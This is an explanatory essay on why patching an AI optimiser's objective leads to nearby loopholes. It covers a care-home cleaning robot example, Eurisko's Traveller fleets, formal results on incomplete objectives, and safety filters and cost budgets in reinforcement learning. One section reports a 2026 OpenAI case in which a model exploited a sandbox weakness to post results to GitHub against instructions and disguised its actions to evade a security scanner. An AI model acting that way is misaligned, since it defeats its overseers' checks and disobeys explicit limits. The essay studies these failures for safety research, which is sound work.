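In symbols, let Uᵢ be the AI's objective in round i and Xᵢ the bad plan that scores highest on it. The programmers subtract a penalty Pᵢ, which is positive for the plans they have described and zero for all others:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

An acceptable plan now scores highest. Later the AI becomes able to consider more plans, and a new one, Xᵢ₊₁, scores highest instead. It resembles Xᵢ because whatever made Xᵢ score well is still in the objective, and it differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

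The argument works only if the goal favours the bad outcome, or at least the shortcut that leads to it. An AI that chooses actions by their consequences will then find several similar plans with the same attractive consequence.

The optimiser must also have many different plans to choose from. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and be sure that none of them works just like the centre, but nobody can check every way of making a person happy or cleaning a floor.

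Finally, the prohibition has to be narrower than the reason behind it. Yudkowsky points out that "poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary. A programmer who lists poisons will leave some out. Chess programs avoid the problem because winning is exactly defined, so nobody has to patch how they evaluate positions.

Yudkowsky also gives the example of people who obey the letter of a law. When a government bans a profitable practice, a similar one that barely complies often replaces it. He admits that law-abiding people are a poor analogy for an algorithm, but the example shows that the pattern also occurs among real people.

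### A cleaning robot in a care home

Suppose a robot scrubs the corridor of a care home. Its score is the number of minutes it takes, lower being better, and the corridor has to be free of dirt at the end. The planner can consider these plans, with invented times:

| Plan | Minutes | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge residents aside and keep scrubbing | 10 | An unsteady resident falls |
| Pull linen trolleys across the bedroom doors so that nobody comes out | 11 | A resident can't reach the toilet, or escape a fire |
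| Leave the doors clear and skip the drying | 12 | Someone slips in the corridor |
| Push the water under the doors into the bedrooms | 13 | Someone slips getting out of bed |
| Use a solvent that dries in seconds | 14 | Flammable fumes build up |
| Wait for people to pass, then scrub and dry | 20 | Very little |

The nudges are gentle enough to stay below the force limit, so every plan passes the motion checks.

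After a resident falls, the manager forbids the robot to touch people. The robot can still keep people out of the corridor in any way that doesn't involve touching them, and the fastest is to block their doors with trolleys. The manager then forbids blocking doors. Residents can come out again, but the new rule doesn't require the corridor floor to be dry, and the robot saves eight minutes by leaving it wet.

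The next rule forbids the robot from leaving the floor wet. If a moisture sensor in the corridor enforces this, the robot can still push the water into the bedrooms. If the manager extends the rule to every floor in the building, using the solvent becomes the best plan because it leaves them all dry.

The robot never aims to hurt anyone. Residents and drying both slow it down, and the harmful plans are fast because they remove one of these delays.

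If each prohibition covers one plan, the manager needs one for every harmful plan that is faster than the fastest safe plan, which here means five. If a better dryer and a quieter time of day brought the safe plan down to 10.5 minutes, the ban on touching people would be enough. Making the safe plan faster can therefore replace several prohibitions, including some for plans that the manager hasn't thought of.

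A penalty, unlike a prohibition, also has to be large enough. Suppose the manager has ruled out the other harmful plans and adds five minutes to the score for a wet corridor. The wet-corridor plan then scores 17, which still beats 20.

A simpler machine wouldn't have this problem. If the robot could choose only between three brush speeds, the manager could test all three. A planner built on a language model can propose actions nobody programmed, such as moving the trolleys. This makes it useful, but it also makes its possible plans hard to list.

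### Eurisko's fleets

The usual historical example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University to discover new rules of thumb. Lenat entered it in a national tournament for the war game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of ships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko modified fleets, simulated battles between them and learned from the results. Its fleet won in 1981, and a new one won in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules to remove the tricks behind the first win.

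*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes one of the tricks. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage away from the battle in ships that carried fuel. Eurisko's fleet used warships for this and swapped them with any front-line ships that suffered moderate damage. For 1982, the organisers made the exchange slower. Lenat writes that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility.

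The self-sinking ship fits Yudkowsky's argument well because the fleet still gained from removing damaged ships, and the new rule didn't forbid sinking them.

The rest of the 1982 fleet fits the argument less well. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, whereas most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. In some retellings, Eurisko kept much the same strategy, which is hard to reconcile with that description. It found new loopholes, but many were very different from the old ones. This is arguably worse for someone writing prohibitions, since checking only plans similar to a forbidden one would have missed most of the new fleet.

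Almost everything known about Eurisko's part in the wins comes from Lenat. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) adds that the organisers announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament and later asked Lenat not to compete again. But Johnson was a journalist relying on Lenat's papers and interviews with him. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code, which Lenat had kept to himself, has turned up in public archives. It also notes that there were few eyewitnesses.

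Lenat also reviewed Eurisko's results after about every twelve hours of running time, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40%. The wins were public, so they are easier to believe than any exact account of what the program did alone. The story is decent evidence that a search for high scores can defeat a round of patches, but weaker evidence about what a machine would do without a person guiding the search.

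### Variables that the score leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more general version of the worry in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimising over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables.

The amount of water on the corridor floor is such a variable. It isn't in the score, but suppose that more water loosens dirt faster, so each extra litre saves a few seconds of scrubbing. The fastest plan then uses as much water as the pump can deliver. The optimiser has no reason to change the colour of the robot's warning light, which isn't in the score either and doesn't affect speed. Whether Russell's "often" is right therefore depends on how many of the things people care about also affect the score.

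*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether the remark holds when an objective requires only plausible values. A robot that has to finish within 25 minutes gains nothing from extra water if it already takes 20. But if its score falls with every minute it finishes before or after a 20-minute target, it gains from making its work more predictable, which it could do by locking the residents in their rooms.

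*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. A robot that isn't sure how the pump behaves at full power might well stay below it, because a burst hose would slow it down. This seems right, but uncertainty encourages caution only about things that affect the score. A resident slipping an hour after the robot has left doesn't affect its time, so the robot has no reason to guard against that, however uncertain it is.

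### What Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove formal versions of this worry. They describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, all of which people care about. People's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, its floor bᵢ.

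The robot's score depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. It rises with each of these J attributes, and the robot increases the score as far as the limits allow.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every attribute not included in the score ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that is included.

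Ending at the floor isn't always bad, and the route there can look good for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. It has four attributes, utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The same numbers work for the corridor. Let the attributes be speed, cleanliness, dry floors and free doorways, with a floor of zero for each, and let the score include only speed and cleanliness. Suppose that the robot first uses up spare resources and then takes equally from dryness and doorways:

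| Speed and cleanliness, each | Dry floors and free doorways, each | Robot's score | Utility to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below 16. A manager who assessed the robot during the first half would conclude that a higher score meant a better corridor.

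In this example, people's utility can't fall below 14.1, because dryness and doorways can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It requires that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every level u, optimising an incomplete score eventually lowers utility to u or below, provided that some attribute outside the score has a low enough floor.

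For example, suppose x is speed and y is the residents' safety, with utility U = x + y and the limit eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The robot starts at x = y = 0 and is scored only on x. However much safety it gives up, x can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the floor for safety is −10, the robot lowers safety to −10 and utility ends at about −9.3. If the floor is −100, utility ends at about −99.3. Giving up those last 90 units of safety raises speed by less than 0.0001, but the robot still does it because its score doesn't count safety.

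In this model, a prohibition raises the minimum value of one attribute, and that attribute then falls only to the new minimum. The theorem still applies if another attribute that the score leaves out can fall far enough, so protecting nine of ten attributes doesn't guarantee nine tenths of the safety.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, though: the robot optimises without end, its score always rises with more of what it measures, and nobody ever changes the score. A robot that does one corridor and returns to its dock might stop at the third row of the table. A score that gives full marks for any time under 20 minutes isn't strictly increasing, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the model, every attribute also draws on the same limited resources, but a robot can often protect something without giving up anything else, for example by steering around a walking frame when there is plenty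 of room.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to have the robot leave every attribute outside its score exactly as it found it. Any gain in score is then a real gain, provided the score matches people's preferences about the attributes it does include. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the list of excluded attributes is long and unknown. The second remedy, also a form of patching, is for people to revise the score at regular intervals so that it covers whatever they care about most at that moment. This works in their model because the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and because it never lowers an attribute without using the resources this frees. Without the second assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the robot off at once.

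A score that rewards the right goal can still produce the wrong behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses scores that also give a small reward for a useful step towards the goal. In its main example, the policy with the highest average score stays at that step and never reaches the goal. Similarly, a cleaning robot that earned a few points each time it filled its tank might keep filling it instead of cleaning.

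### Learning the rule behind the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong suggests that the AI should treat each patch as an example to learn from. He describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase, after which its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one. Instead of learning a separate rule for each colour, the robot could work out what the prohibitions have in common and stop breaking vases.

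Armstrong hoped that an AI would generalise much more widely. From rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people, it might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of examples is rich enough for that, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. He later said he no longer really agrees with the post.

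One reader replied that trained neural networks tend to find the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another answered that this helps only when the simplest rule is the one people want. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest explanation of every reward so far. In the care home, the prohibitions on wet floors, touching people and blocking doors all fit the rule "don't endanger the residents", but they also fit "don't do anything the manager will find out about".

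Unlike Armstrong's robot, a planner built on a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it would probably interpret a ban on breaking white vases as covering vases of any colour. But the planner also has to act on that interpretation. If the corridor robot's score still counts only minutes, its planner can correctly explain why the manager banned wet floors and still choose the solvent.

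### Broad prohibitions

Another reader of Armstrong's post argued that a sensible manager wouldn't issue such narrow rules. In the reader's example, a child breaks a white vase while sweeping the shop and his grandfather shouts at him, but the child doesn't conclude that he may break the other stock. The reader added that people who patch today's chatbots usually know how to write a fairly general patch.

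Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, goes further in a comment on the Arbital article. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a system that maximises X while excluding some bad solutions, because the design looks doomed. He takes the argument as a reason to avoid AIs that maximise an explicitly defined goal, and he expects most reasonable people to be exploring better designs. Yudkowsky replies that he expects the alternatives to turn out to maximise something too once their designers fill in the details. Neither offers evidence about what developers will do. The corridor robot example depends on a developer scoring the robot on time alone, which a competent developer of care-home robots would be unlikely to do deliberately. A developer could still do so by accident if time is easy to measure and falls are rare.

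In the corridor, a broad prohibition such as "Do nothing that makes it harder or more dangerous for residents to move about" rules out most of the bad plans at once. But it arguably doesn't cover the fumes, and it might stop the robot from putting out a wet-floor sign, because the sign narrows the corridor. The broader the wording, the more somebody has to judge whether a plan falls under it. If the planner makes that judgment and gains from a lenient reading, it may find one.

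Yudkowsky concludes that designers should list what an AI may do, since a list of what it may not do has to grow whenever the AI can think of more plans. If designers forget to put a plan on the permitted list, the robot can't carry it out. The drawback is that a robot with a short list can't do everything its owner asks.

### Planners with nothing to gain

A planner that gains nothing from the bad outcome, or from the shortcut that causes it, doesn't search for a way round a prohibition. Suppose there are 200 workable ways to clean the corridor, only the five in the table are harmful, and the manager forbids one of those five. A planner that picks from the remaining 199 without regard to speed has a 4 in 199 chance, about 2%, of picking a harmful one. A planner that picks the fastest is certain to pick a harmful one. If speed and harm were unrelated, its chance would also be about 2%, so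 the danger comes from the link between them.

The argument therefore applies mainly to a planner that pursues a wrong goal, such as the tea robot scored only on how many seconds it takes. If its developers forbid the low table, it will use the next nearest surface, whether or not the toddler can reach it.

The argument doesn't apply to harm done by mistake. A planner that put the kettle on the low table because it failed to detect the toddler has no reason to prefer other places within a child's reach. It still hasn't detected the child, so it might repeat the mistake, but one good prohibition can remove most of the risk.

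A user who gives harmful instructions already has the goal and can search for a way to achieve it that the rules allow. If the robot refuses to hide an old man's crutch, his abuser can ask it to tidy the hall, and then to put everything it has tidied in the loft. Even a planner that is harmless in itself could shorten the search if it tries very hard to satisfy requests, by suggesting a plan the rules allow.

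### Software agents that worked around restrictions in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour close to what Yudkowsky predicted. The company had given some staff access to a model that works alone for long periods. In one evaluation, the model was instructed to post results only on Slack, an internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model's sandbox, a closed environment, should have prevented it from posting there, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and followed the benchmark's instructions, publishing the results on GitHub.

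In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what the scanner was looking for and continued. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its recorded reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI remarks that each step can look acceptable alone even when nobody would approve the whole sequence.

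Earlier models gave up when they met the sandbox's limits, so the barrier was adequate until a model was more persistent, much as the patches in Yudkowsky's story hold until the AI can consider more plans. The model was trying to finish the tasks people had given it and doesn't seem to have had a sinister goal. It apparently gave the restrictions too little weight compared with finishing. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which may explain some of the unwanted behaviour, but not the scanner case, where the model described what it was getting around.

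OpenAI says it paused access, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can stop it. By its own assessment, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and everything they missed was of low severity. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

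OpenAI's cases involved computer accounts and files, and Eurisko's involved a game, so neither shows a robot working around a prohibition. The robot tests by Robocurve and Google DeepMind's persuasion prompts don't either, because they measure how often a robot or its planner complies with a dangerous request, not which plan it chooses after a rule blocks its first choice. The behaviour could carry over to robots, because the planner in a modern robot is often a similar kind of model and issues its plans as text. But a robot that spent an hour trying one method after another in a corridor would be easier to notice than a program doing so in a sandbox.

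Researchers could test this safely in simulation by giving two planners the same task and scoring only one on speed. They would forbid both from using the fastest harmful plan, then count how often each planner's next choice is harmful. If the planner scored on speed chose harmful plans no more often than the other, the prohibition would not be pushing it towards them.

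## Why optimised policies settle at the edge of their limits

Most motion checks limit a quantity, such as speed, force or distance, and don't forbid any plan outright. An optimiser can therefore keep the same plan and push the quantity to its limit. The robot then passes every check but has no margin if a sensor reads slightly wrong or a brake acts slightly late.

### A speed cap and its multiplier

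Suppose the kitchen robot must roll 6 metres to the table as quickly as possible, under a speed cap of 0.5 metres per second. Ignoring acceleration, the trip takes 6/v seconds at speed v. Going slower than the cap makes the trip longer, so the best speed is exactly 0.5 metres per second and the trip takes 12 seconds. The cap is an active constraint, which means the optimal solution meets it exactly and loosening it would improve the score.

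To find an optimum of this kind, mathematicians add a price for exceeding the limit:

minimise 6/v + λ(v − c)

At the optimum, the slope of this expression with respect to v is zero, so the multiplier is λ = 6/v² = 6/0.5² = 24. The multiplier is the rate at which loosening the cap would save time, so raising the cap by 0.05 metres per second should save about 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 seconds. The actual saving is 1.1 seconds, because the rate falls as the robot gets faster.

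A limit that doesn't lower the robot's score has a multiplier of zero. If a robot carrying a full mug loses points for spilling, its best speed might be 0.3 metres per second, and raising a cap that already allows that speed would change nothing. Optimised policies therefore settle only at the limits that lower their score. Safety limits often do, since a robot can usually finish sooner by moving faster or passing closer to people.

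A policy can settle at the edge of its limits even when its goal is right. If developers reward a robot for speed, it drives at its speed cap even when it has all its facts right and is serving exactly the tea its owner wanted.

### The fastest permitted approach to a person

A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary. Suppose the filter has to keep the arm at least 0.5 metres from a visitor, so h is the distance minus 0.5 metres, and α(h) = 2h per second. The arm starts 1.0 metre away, and its policy always takes the fastest approach that the filter permits. The barrier condition then holds with equality:

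rate of change of h = −2h, so h(t) = 0.5 × e^(−2t)

| Time | Distance to the visitor | Margin h | Permitted approach speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.000 m | 0.500 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.568 m | 0.068 m | 0.14 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.509 m | 0.009 m | 0.02 m/s |

In theory, h never reaches zero. But suppose the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 centimetres. The true margin is then h − 0.02, which reaches zero when 0.5 × e^(−2t) = 0.02, after about 1.6 seconds. After that, the arm is inside the stand-off distance even though the filter is working as designed, and it ends up 48 centimetres from the visitor. If the policy had stopped at h = 0.10, the same sensor error would have left a true margin of 8 centimetres.

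The breach is small and happens when the arm is moving at only 4 centimetres per second, so it hardly matters for a bare arm.

A real controller also updates its command at intervals, which adds an error of its own. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove a bound for a robot that moves at the commanded velocity and updates every Δt seconds. Writing h₀ for the starting margin and a for the constant approach rate (2 per second in the example), they show that after k steps

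h ≥ (1 − aΔt)^k × h₀ − μ/(aΔt)

Here μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The starting margin fades as the robot approaches, but the error term remains, so after a long approach the bound guarantees only that h is above −μ/(aΔt). This means h could be slightly negative, which would put the robot just past the boundary. This possible violation shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, and Yang and colleagues consider steps of a hundredth of a second or less short enough in practice.

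### A filter added after training

Whether a trained policy goes to the boundary depends on how its developers combined training with the limits. The simplest method is to train the policy without limits, then put a filter between it and the motors. The policy never encounters the limits or the filter in training, so it doesn't learn to avoid the limits or depend on the filter. It outputs whatever actions scored well in training, and the filter holds the robot at the boundary whenever those actions would cross it.

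A safety filter can be very effective at preventing collisions. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports tests of an undertrained driving policy in four traffic scenarios, with five 30-second runs of each. The policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions without the filter, depending on the scenario, and none with it.

Adding a safety filter after training often lowers performance, though. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested this on a simulated drone following a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without crossing the boundary. A policy trained without limits scored 222 out of a possible 250 points on its own and 200 with a filter. The filtered flight was also jerky, because the policy kept steering against the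 filter.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, found a much larger loss with policies that had learned to handle objects by imitating people. They ran 100 trials of each of three simulated tasks while a ball moved around the table. The policies succeeded in 70% of trials on average with the safety interventions switched off, but in only 4% with a barrier filter. The researchers attribute this drop to the filter pushing the arm into positions that the human demonstrations didn't cover. A filter that only braked the arm along its intended path kept the success rate at 69% or 72%, depending on whether it allowed gentle contact. Much of the loss from a late filter may therefore come from how it intervenes, and braking along the path is an easy improvement when stopping is safe.

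### A filter inside the training loop

Developers can also keep the filter on throughout training, so that the policy earns its score from what the robot does after any correction.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not cost any performance in the long run. They assume a perfect filter of the least restrictive kind. The argument has two halves:

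- The filter leaves safe commands alone, so every safe policy is still available and earns the same score as before.
- The filter makes every other policy behave safely, so no policy can earn more than the best safe one.

The best policy under the filter therefore performs as well as the best safe policy without it. The theorem also assumes that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded and that the robot's dynamics don't change over time.

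In experiments with a simulated car, one filter tested each command by simulating what would happen if the car then tried to stop. With this filter, the car never broke a limit in five training runs on each of two tasks. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than two methods without a filter. The filtered policies scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

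The theorem doesn't require the policy to keep away from the boundary. If the fastest safe route runs along it, the trained policy will take that route. Training also doesn't discourage unsafe commands. If the filter limits an approach to 0.2 metres per second, commands of 0.5 and 5 metres per second are both reduced to 0.2 and earn the same score. The policy can therefore learn to rely on the filter to make its commands safe.

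Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this by testing their drone policies with and without the filter. They also subtracted points during training whenever the filter corrected a command, in proportion to the squared size of the correction:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
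| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the policy could hardly fly without its filter. With a penalty weight of 10, it learned to stay inside the limits well enough to score the same with or without the filter, although it varied a good deal between runs. Even then it sometimes broke the limits with the filter off, which no policy did with the filter on. On a real drone, training with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 raised the filtered score from 264 to 316 out of 375.

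Yang and colleagues got a similar result with a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with only a filter succeeded in 98.8% of them with the filter on but only 38.7% with it off, worse than a policy that had never had a filter (51.4%). When the researchers also rewarded the policy for proposing safe commands, it succeeded in 92.7% of layouts without the filter. But a policy trained with the reward alone succeeded in 91.9%, so most of what the policy trained with both learned about avoiding the limit seems to have come from the reward.

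Yang and colleagues present the filter as removable after training, which spares a humanoid robot the computation and makes it less dependent on noisy position estimates. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it. For the point robot, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, an increase that would be hard to justify in a home if the filter can run at all.

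*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) compares several training methods in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tried to reach the other's end of a small field, and lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The policy trained with a filter won 76.5% of its games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. Four other policies, trained with penalties, cost budgets or early termination, won between 37% and 56%. Adding the same filter to these four after training made them about as safe, with no violations in 84% to 92% of games, but they still won only 41% to 54%. The filter was a learned approximation, which helps explain why one game in ten still contained a violation.

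*FAITH* (2026) describes another method that trains the policy through a learned filter, with no safety term in the reward. The paper acknowledges that the method's formal guarantee doesn't cover the deployed robot. Such a filter's errors are likely to matter more if the policy relies on the filter than if it avoids the boundary by itself.

### A budget for unsafe moments

Constrained reinforcement learning usually has no filter. The developers assign a cost to unsafe moments, for example one point for every time step above a speed limit, and set a budget d for the average total cost of an episode. Writing J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost, the problem is

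maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

Many methods solve this problem with the same kind of multiplier as in the speed-cap example. They train the policy to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d) and adjust λ during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that λ grows when the policy exceeds the budget, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour. When the policy is under budget, λ shrinks. If unsafe moments bring in extra reward, this process can settle only where J_C equals d, so the policy learns to use its whole budget.

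*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats this adjustment as a feedback controller, like a thermostat, to reduce swings in cost during training. The procedure in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) finishes early only once the average cost is within a small tolerance of the budget, so it would not finish early with a policy well under budget.

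The budget limits average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have some very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well inside a budget of 25. If each episode were one trip across a kitchen and the robot made ten trips a day, it would make about one very unsafe trip a day.

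Five standard methods were tested on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, and each trained policy was run for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. One method met the budget, with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and the method earned about a ninth of the best method's reward. Some of these results come from only one or two training runs.

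Stricter constraints helped in some tasks but not in others. In a navigation task with many hazards, the researchers tried four kinds of stricter constraint, and each time the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within budget. In two running tasks, where the only constraint was a speed limit, they brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget and kept most of the reward. One way was to train with a lower budget than the real one. They suggest that stricter constraints work if the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A robot can run just below a speed limit and still make good progress, but a robot surrounded by hazards may have no safe route that is also quick.

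Budgets are still much better than no constraint. In Safety Gym, a test suite that OpenAI released in 2019, unconstrained policies earned high rewards while violating the safety costs, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The survey also describes SafeVLA, a more recent method that lowered a robot model's total safety cost while maintaining its success at tasks. But when *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on eight simulated tasks in which higher reward usually brings more cost, none was best on all eight.

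A policy can also meet its budget in training and exceed it elsewhere. Wu and colleagues tested their policies on a real four-legged robot against a human opponent, with ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. One policy trained with a cost budget committed a violation in every round as attacker. It committed none as defender, but only because it wandered across the field without challenging the human.

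A developer can come closer to limiting each action individually. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy within its average budget can still take isolated unsafe actions. Its method therefore calculates a limit for every step from the remaining budget and time.

### How errors and repetition use up the margin

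A policy that stays well inside its limits can absorb small errors that would put the robot over the limit if it operated at the boundary. Suppose the distance sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A robot that stops where the sensor shows zero margin is too close about half the time, while one that stops where the sensor shows 3 centimetres to spare is too close about once in 740 times.

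Delay can do more damage. If the arm starts 1.0 metre from the visitor, as before, but the filter works from distances that are 0.3 seconds old, the filter always permits the speed that would have been right 0.3 seconds earlier, when the arm was farther away. The arm crosses the 0.5-metre line after about 0.6 seconds and gets to within 0.44 metres of the visitor before the filter makes it retreat.

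Optimisation also selects for errors. Imagine 1,000 possible shortcuts past the visitor, each of which would bring the arm exactly to the boundary, and a check that requires 3 centimetres to spare. If the sensor errors are independent, each shortcut has a 1 in 740 chance of passing the check by mistake. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 1/740)^1000 ≈ 0.74

If measurement errors let some routes pass a check they should fail, a policy that searches for the fastest permitted route will probably choose one of them. A margin that is large enough for a single measurement can therefore be too small when the policy searches through many measured routes.

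Even a robot with perfect sensors can do harm through repetition. Suppose a care robot holds a heat pack against the foot of a man who has little feeling there, and the pack keeps his skin at 45 °C. By Moritz and Henriques' relation, irreversible damage takes about three hours at that temperature, so the designer limits each session to two hours. A robot rewarded for every minute of warmth uses the full two hours, and two sessions in a row total four. If the skin hasn't recovered in between, the man is burned, although neither session broke the limit. A human carer who usually removes the pack after an hour could make the same two visits without harming him. A limit on total exposure would prevent this, but to set one the designer has to realise that exposure adds up.

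### When a limit is safe at its edge

Operating at a limit is not wrong in itself. If a designer has set a speed cap so that every permitted speed is harmless, a robot that drives at the cap is doing what the designer approved, and slowing it down only delays its task. On this view, if a robot does harm at the edge of a limit, the limit was badly set and should be corrected.

For many errors this is right, and the correction is simple. If the sensor can be wrong by at most 2 centimetres, the filter can use a stand-off of 0.52 metres where 0.50 is enough. The policy still goes to the edge, but the true distance never falls below 0.50 metres. A margin large enough to cover the worst error within a stated bound is called a robust margin. Any random error within the bound is then harmless. The search through 1,000 shortcuts is harmless too, because no shortcut can look more than 2 centimetres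 better than it is.

Reducing the approach rate helps with delay. In the visitor example, the arm doesn't cross the boundary as long as the approach rate times the delay is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the arm overshoots at a rate of 2 per second, where the product is 0.6, but stays outside at 1 per second, where it is 0.3. But the lower rate does little about the constant sensor error, because it only postpones when the true margin runs out, from 1.6 seconds to 3.2.

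Römer and colleagues built a bounded measurement error and a maximum speed for people and moving objects into their braking filter. They also set its limits according to the injury they wanted to prevent. A robot taking a toy brick from someone's hand could make contact with at most 0.265 joules of kinetic energy if the hand was free to move, and 0.014 joules if the robot could trap it. When the robot put a fork into a person's mouth, the limit was 0.001 joules, because the fork might hit an eye. Running at the edge of such a limit seems acceptable, since the people who set it accounted for the fork and the injury it could cause.

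A cost budget can have a margin too. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that aiming further below the budget makes violations exponentially rarer. The margin has to cover the error in the policy's cost predictions, which adds up over an episode. With an error of up to 0.01 per step, the total can reach 10 over 1,000 steps, so a policy with a budget of 25 has to aim for 15 to guarantee that its average cost per episode stays within the budget.

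A robust margin works only if the model's errors stay within the assumed bound, and a bound large enough to cover every error can be very restrictive. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far a real drone's movements differed from their filter's model. The largest error was 0.127, six times the largest in simulation. Because the measurements contained many outliers, the team designed the filter for errors of up to 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. This was reasonable, since a margin for the worst outlier would have restricted the drone much more, but the filter was no longer guaranteed to handle every error they had already observed. They also let the filter exceed its limits slightly, at a penalty, so that it could always find a command.

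Hsu and colleagues consider it appropriate to allow a small chance of failure when the stakes are limited, such as when a robot vacuum cleaner might occasionally bump into something. An optimised policy is likely to use up that allowance too if doing so saves time, so a designer who allows one failure in 100,000 movements should expect roughly that rate.

The defence also doesn't apply to variables without a limit, and a limit that is right for one task can be wrong for the next. A stand-off of 50 centimetres may be enough for an empty gripper but too short for one holding a full kettle, and a policy rewarded for speed will go as close as the limit allows in both cases.

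## Filters that know what the robot is holding and what is nearby

A filter could set a wider stand-off by itself if it had the information that the gripper holds a full kettle. Researchers have tried two ways of supplying such information. One is to have a language model list dangerous combinations of objects, and then to turn each into a region the gripper may not enter. The other is to train a neural network on recordings that include accidents, so it can predict which movements lead to them.

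### From labelled objects to forbidden regions

Brunke and colleagues use a language model to write the limits for a seven-jointed arm that carries one object at a time. They call a limit such as "no water over a laptop" a semantic constraint, because it depends on what the objects are as well as where they are.

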